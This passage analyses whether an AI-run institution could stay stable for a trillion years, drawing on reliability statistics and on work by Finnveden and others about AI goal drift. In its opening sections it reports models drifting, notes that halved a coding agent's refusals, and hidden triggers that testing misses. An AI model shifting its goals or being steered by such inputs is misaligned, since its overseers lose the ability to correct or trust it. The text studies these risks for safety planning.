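The simplest remedy that Finnveden and colleagues propose is to reset an AI often to a state that its makers have tested. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently shifting the AI's goals, an AI that is never reset has a 63% chance of having drifted after 10,000 tasks. With a reset after each task, the chance that it has drifted at any given time stays at about 0.01%. The second test by Shao and colleagues supports this, since the unsafe answers disappeared when the models had no records to read. But long projects need records, and several models still drifted in the takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues, which was in effect a reset that kept the files.

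Some tasks therefore need an experienced AI, and Finnveden and colleagues would have less-changed versions supervise it. They admit that a good decision can easily sound terrible in a short summary. A doctor from 1800 who heard only that surgeons now stop a patient's heart and cut it open might call it murder. So the supervisors need either a strict standard for what counts as a fair summary or a high bar for overruling the experienced AI. A high bar lets small changes through, which can add up if each version is judged only by the one before it. Checking every version against the original prevents that, but the original knows the least about the present world.

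Tests before deployment can also miss bad behaviour that is triggered by an input the testers can't produce. For example, an AI could behave well until it sees the factors of some enormous number. Such factors are easy to check, but may be impossible for anyone to find in advance, so no test would include them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closer supervision whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and tools that read the AI's internal workings. These tools might let a supervisor notice that a goal has changed without reading the argument that changed it.

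If the verdict of the differently briefed originals mentioned earlier depends on the order in which they hear the evidence, something irrelevant is influencing it. When a question has too many possible answers for a vote, a few copies could propose plans and a majority could approve or reject them. This approach should work well against errors caused by how the evidence happens to be presented, but not against an argument that misleads the original in any order.

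Another option is to keep dangerous inputs away from the AI. Weak systems could learn to recognize and block arguments that had caused trouble before, and the institution could make a safe but imperfect choice for the affected decisions. The experiments suggest such inputs would be hard to recognize. The notes that halved a coding agent's refusals were ordinary advice about fixing software. In the trading simulation, the most effective messages appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful, harmless or honest, qualities its makers had trained into it.

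The most extreme remedy is to stop progress. An institution that halted philosophy could keep even an incoherent set of values, because nobody would discover the incoherence. If it also halted technology and social change, it would rarely meet a situation that its founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues point out that stopping could be fatal if the institution could not yet leave Earth. Some new situations would also arise anyway, as stars aged and machines wore out in new ways. And an institution whose goals include learning what is right could not use this remedy, because stopping would violate those goals.

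Together, the remedies give strong reason to think that an institution could greatly reduce drift. Finnveden and colleagues' view that it could practically eliminate unwanted drift needs stronger support, because over a trillion years even a very rare failure of judgment will recur many times.

### A billion billion decisions

Suppose the institution makes a million important decisions a year, or 10¹⁸ over a trillion years. To keep the chance of a single wrong one below 1%, the error rate must be below 1 in 10²⁰ per decision. Fifteen AI judges vote on each case, and each is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least eight judges are, which has a probability of about

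C(15, 8) × 0.001⁸ = 6,435 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻²¹.

Over 10¹⁸ decisions, that gives a 0.64% chance of any wrong verdict, which is within the budget. Thirteen judges would not be enough.

Now suppose that one case in a million misleads all the judges, perhaps with an argument that exploits a flaw in their shared training. The institution will make about 10¹² wrong decisions, and a panel of a thousand judges would make just as many. This is another common-cause failure, caused by a confusing case instead of a faulty update.

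Cases that are merely harder than usual do less harm. If one case in a million raises each judge's error rate to 10%, but the judges still err independently, the panel of fifteen will make about 34 million wrong decisions. A panel of 57 would bring the total risk back under 1%. The institution therefore needs to know how its judges fail as well as how often:

| What happens in one case in a million | Wrong decisions by 15 judges | Would more judges help? |
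|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.0064 expected | Not needed |
| Each judge errs 10% of the time, independently | 34 million | Yes, 57 are enough |
| All judges err together | 1 trillion | No |

Judges are harder to make independent than memory chips. Fifteen copies of one model, with the same briefing and identical arithmetic, will all return the same verdict. Taking a vote will catch a chip that miscalculates but won't improve the judgment. Rounding differences would produce some disagreement, mostly in close cases. Different briefings help more, and judges with different designs and training might help even more, provided they agree on what the goal is.

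Most wrong decisions need not change the institution's goals. If a panel approves a badly designed power station, people may suffer, but the next panel is still restored from the same reference copy of the goals and can order repairs. If a panel approves a change to the reference copy itself, every later judge is restored from the new version, and the repair process overwrites any old copy that differs from it. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a similar contrast in AI training, where some hardware errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. The size of the initial error does not reliably predict which will happen.

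The institution can therefore accept many ordinary mistakes if it rarely lets anyone edit the reference copy. If one proposed edit in a million misleads every judge, a 1% limit on the total risk allows about 10,000 proposals over a trillion years, or one every 100 million years. That may be too few for an institution that has to keep its concepts up to date. It could instead forbid edits and store each new interpretation beside the original, so that later judges can reject bad interpretations. The original would then survive any number of them, but some decisions would still be irreversible. For example, if a panel were tricked into handing the repair process to an enemy, no later panel could correct the mistake.

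## Deciding how much confidence the calculation deserves

If random bit flips are independent, the repair works and the arithmetic is right, seven copies of a petabyte have about a 5 in 10¹² chance of losing a bit to those flips within a trillion years. The chance that at least one of these assumptions is false is far larger than 5 in 10¹².

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point into a formula. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

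P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A calculation gives only P(*X* given *A*), the probability of an event *X* if the argument *A* behind the calculation is sound. Suppose a storage model puts the chance of data loss at 1 in 10¹¹, but the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, in which case the data would have a 10% chance of being lost. The chance that the model is wrong and the data is lost is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the model is right and the data is lost is only about 1 in 10¹¹, so the total is about 1 in 10,000, ten million times the model's figure.

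Both assumed numbers favor the model. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. If the model is wrong, the archive's chance of failure could easily be near 100% rather than 10%, because even a very rare hazard that the model overlooked would have time to occur over a trillion years.

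Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. The storage figures rest on probability and coding theory, which few people doubt, and the arithmetic is short enough for anyone to repeat. Most of the doubt is about the model, and that doubt grows with the period, because a share of common-cause failures that hardly matters over a century can be fatal over a million years.

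Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, an error in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when an estimate is already tiny, they argue, almost any other value is higher. *Probing the Improbable* also explains how arguments can help even though each might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. For storage, this would require a second argument that does not also assume independent errors.

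In one extreme case, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of the reasoning behind the number, even though the disaster may well be practically impossible.

### What a clean record can establish

Testing is not a practical way around the argument, because it would take too long. If a system fails at a constant rate *h* per year, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* system-years is e^(−*hn*), which drops to 5% when *hn* is about 3. So after *n* system-years without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. If a hundred systems ran for a century without failing, the limit would be about 3 in 10,000 per year. The failure budget allows 1 in 10¹⁴ per year, which is 30 billion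 times lower. Testing to that level would take a million systems running for 300 million years without a failure.

Even the figure of 3 in 10,000 covers only failures that affect systems separately. A hundred archives on one planet count as a single test of any event that would destroy them all. For such events, a century without a failure sets an upper limit of 3/100, or 3% per year.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will survive a further time *t* with probability

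*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a century without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another century and a 1 in 10 billion chance of lasting another trillion years. To have a 99% chance of lasting another trillion years, it would first need to run for 99 trillion years without a failure.

That observer is unrealistically ignorant, since engineers know something about what they build. But Littlewood and Strigini show how strong this prior knowledge would have to be. In their example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must in effect believe before the test begins that the system is that reliable. A developer's past successes don't justify such a belief. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is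 92% after ten successes.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would have to run for over a million years, on average, before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. Fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and found that the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The archive's yearly limit is nearly 90 million times stricter than this requirement.

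Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run very long tests on simulated machines, and note that they never claimed a fixed numerical limit. With more testing, though, the doubt becomes whether the test equipment and whatever judges the results are reliable. An institution could simulate a trillion years of its archive in an afternoon, but the simulation would contain only the hazards somebody thought to include.

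### Storage lifetimes and "eleven nines"

For decades, storage engineers have quoted a mean time to data loss. For an array of *n* disks that can survive the loss of one, the usual formula is

μ ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)λ²),

where λ is the rate at which a disk fails and μ is the rate at which a replacement is rebuilt. With eight disks that last a million hours each on average, and a rebuild time of one day, it gives about 85,000 years.

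*Mean time to meaningless*, by Greenan, Plank and Wylie, argues that a calculated mean time to data loss should not be taken as a prediction. One archive design had an estimated mean time to data loss of 1,400 years, but that figure is of very little use for judging the chance of losing data during the ten years that someone might use the archive. The formula also assumes that failure rates are constant, whereas disks wear out and their errors cluster. Because the model is memoryless, it treats the old disks as new each time one is replaced, which overstates reliability. If another disk fails during a rebuild, the model discards the progress already made, which understates reliability.

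*Reliability Models for Highly Fault-tolerant Storage Systems* (Resch and Volvovski, 2013) finds that the common model is suitable for arrays that tolerate one failure but inaccurate for those that tolerate more, including plain triple copies. Finnveden's estimate doesn't use that model, but it also assumes that the risk is the same every day, however old the equipment is.

Cloud providers advertise figures that are closer to the archive's. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3* describes a service "designed to provide" 99.999999999% durability ("eleven nines") over a given year, or a 1 in 100 billion chance of losing a particular file each year. Even if the service meets that figure, the risk is a thousand times the archive's yearly limit. A file stored at that rate for a trillion years would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving.

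The figure also covers less than a customer might assume. Akamai's *Data durability* claims eleven nines for a code that splits each file into eight pieces and adds four more, based on an analysis of hardware failures. The calculation leaves out natural disasters, fire, water damage, human error, software defects and intruders who get into a customer's account. Amazon designs its standard service to survive the loss of one availability zone, but all the zones in a region lie within 100 km of each other. Amazon offers a separate feature that keeps old versions of files to guard against mistakes by users and applications.

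James Cowling, who designed Dropbox's storage system and modelled its durability, calls figures such as eleven nines meaningless, because competent providers lose data through bugs and operator error rather than disk failures. That may be too harsh, since a provider can use the calculation to check that it has enough disks. But in the formula of Ord and colleagues, eleven nines is P(*X* given *A*), and most real losses fall under the other term, which covers the cases where the argument *A* is wrong.

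### Hazard rates that fall

A defender of the trillion-year claim has a good reply to the testing argument, which is that hazard rates need not stay constant. A flaw in a design is either there from the start or it isn't. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this fact to explain how regulators can reasonably approve aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a serious failure, and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of surviving *n* flights is then

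*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first never changes. If careful inspection justifies a *p* of 99%, the chance of survival stays above 99% however many flights there are. For an archive, the requirement becomes 99% confidence in one fact about the design, instead of a yearly failure rate below 1 in 10¹⁴. That is hard, but people sometimes achieve that kind of confidence. If ten separate parts of the system each had to be free of fatal flaws, 99.9% confidence in each would be enough.

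The same reasoning produces a hazard rate that falls with time. Suppose an archive has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. Nobody knows how often the flaw would strike, but the average over the possibilities (which follow an exponential distribution) is once in a hundred years. The longer the archive lasts, the more likely it is that the flaw is absent or very mild. An observer's estimate of the yearly risk after *t* years is then, to within about 1%,

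*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ ÷ (1 + *t*/*s*)²,

with *h*₀ equal to 1 in 10,000 and *s* equal to 100 years. Added up over all future time, this rate comes to *h*₀ × *s*, or 1%, which is simply the chance that the flaw was there. Half of the risk falls in the first century and 91% in the first thousand years.

Everything depends on how fast the rate falls. These are the results for a trillion years with the same *h*₀ and *s*:

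| How the yearly rate changes | Sum of the yearly rates | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 100 million | Practically certain |
| Falls as 1/√(1 + *t*/*s*) | 2,000 | Practically certain |
| Falls as 1/(1 + *t*/*s*) | 0.23 | 21% |
| Falls as 1/(1 + *t*/*s*)² | 0.01 | 1% |
| The same, plus a constant 1 in 10¹² | 1.01 | 64% |

The last row shows that the reply is limited, because a constant hazard, even one as rare as once in a trillion years, outweighs everything the institution gained from the declining hazard.

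Testing can confirm the starting failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if 300 systems run for a century without failing, but it can't confirm the later part of the curve. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate takes even more testing than a constant one, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

### Building stability in steps

Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution to lower its own hazard rate over time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they suggest that a dominant power might first pay for only a few decades of stability, then use those decades to secure a few hundred years. It would not need all the money or technology at the start, or even a final decision about what to preserve. They add that some costs, such as enforcing international agreements, are largely fixed, so a few more orders of magnitude of stability might be cheap once the institution has paid them.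 They also note that other factors could make each further step more expensive.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that will very probably last 10 years uses that time to make another 20 years very likely, then another 40, and so on. If the periods keep doubling, 37 of them add up to more than a trillion years.

If each of the 37 periods carried a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 31%. To keep the total at 1%, each period's risk would have to be below about 1 in 3,700, even though the last period would be hundreds of billions of years long. A constant risk per doubling corresponds to the third row of the table. For the fourth row, the risk must also fall from each period to the next. If the first period carried a 0.5% risk and each later period carried half the risk of the one before, the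 total would never exceed 1%.

Aircraft regulators build confidence in a similar way. Tests might cover 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make a billion in its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that approval really rests on confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. A clean record then supports the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this approach for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative forecast over a finite period.

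A record without failures justifies more confidence about the next century than about the next trillion years. Suppose inspection gives 90% confidence that an archive has no fatal flaw, and it then runs for a century without failing. However often the possible flaw strikes, the archive's chance of lasting another century is at least 97.4%. But the guaranteed minimum for a trillion years is only about 90%, because a flaw might be too rare to show up in a century and still be almost certain to strike within a trillion years. Assessing one century at a time makes each century look safe, but it doesn't improve the odds of lasting the full period. Regulators can also ground an aircraft when new evidence suggests it is unsafe, whereas an institution that has lost its goals may have nobody left who wants to restore them.

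### What could make hazards fall fast enough

Ordinary debugging is too slow. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. As total testing time grew from 6,380 units to 74,364, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054. The failure rate fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the testing time, as in the second row of the table. Debugging removes the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Some systems eventually stop improving because a repair is as likely to add a fault as to remove one.

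Near misses are more promising because an institution can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. With six sites and Finnveden's rate of loss, two sites should fail on the same day about once every 180 years, and three about once every 137,000 years. If pairs failed together every decade, the institution would know long before it lost all six sites that their failures were not independent. But it would get no such warning of a faulty update that wiped every site at once.

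Proofs could eliminate whole classes of faults before they cause failures. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such case. A voting program could now be one, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, and without such a record it is hard to justify a *p* of 99.9%.

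Some outside hazards, such as those from rivals, new technologies and natural disasters, could also fall quickly. The hazards from alien civilizations, unknown physics and a confusing case that misleads every AI judge would not fall in the same way. Some hazards might increase as the world became less like the one in which the institution tested its designs.

A record of operating without failure is weaker evidence when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which self-driving cars have completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding a thousand more from an earlier setting raises conservative confidence in their safety from 84.4% to only about 89.9%, where it levels off. That limit depends on what the assessors assumed beforehand, so a longer record in the old setting would hardly help. Similarly, an archive's record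 near the Sun would add only limited confidence in its reliability after it moved to another star.

### The authors' confidence and the storage figures

Finnveden and colleagues think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside aliens. That is far less confidence than the storage figures alone would support. If they mean a probability of 60%, for example, the remaining doubt is 40%, and flipped bits would account for about one part in 80 billion of that doubt with seven copies.

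The two kinds of figure are compatible. When Finnveden and colleagues call an institution "50% likely to be very stable", they mean there is a 50% chance that a far better-informed observer would give it a high chance of lasting. Their estimate has the same form as the aircraft formula, where the probability that the design is sound matters more than anything that happens afterwards. More copies can raise a sound design's chance of survival from 99% to 99.9999%, but they don't change the probability that the design is sound.

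Even if a sound design is possible, the builders still have to find it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers who succeeded would not know it until the system had run for a very long time. A founder who sees a 60% chance that a sound design exists, and a 50% chance of having picked one if it does, should put the chance of success at about 30%, however many copies the system has.
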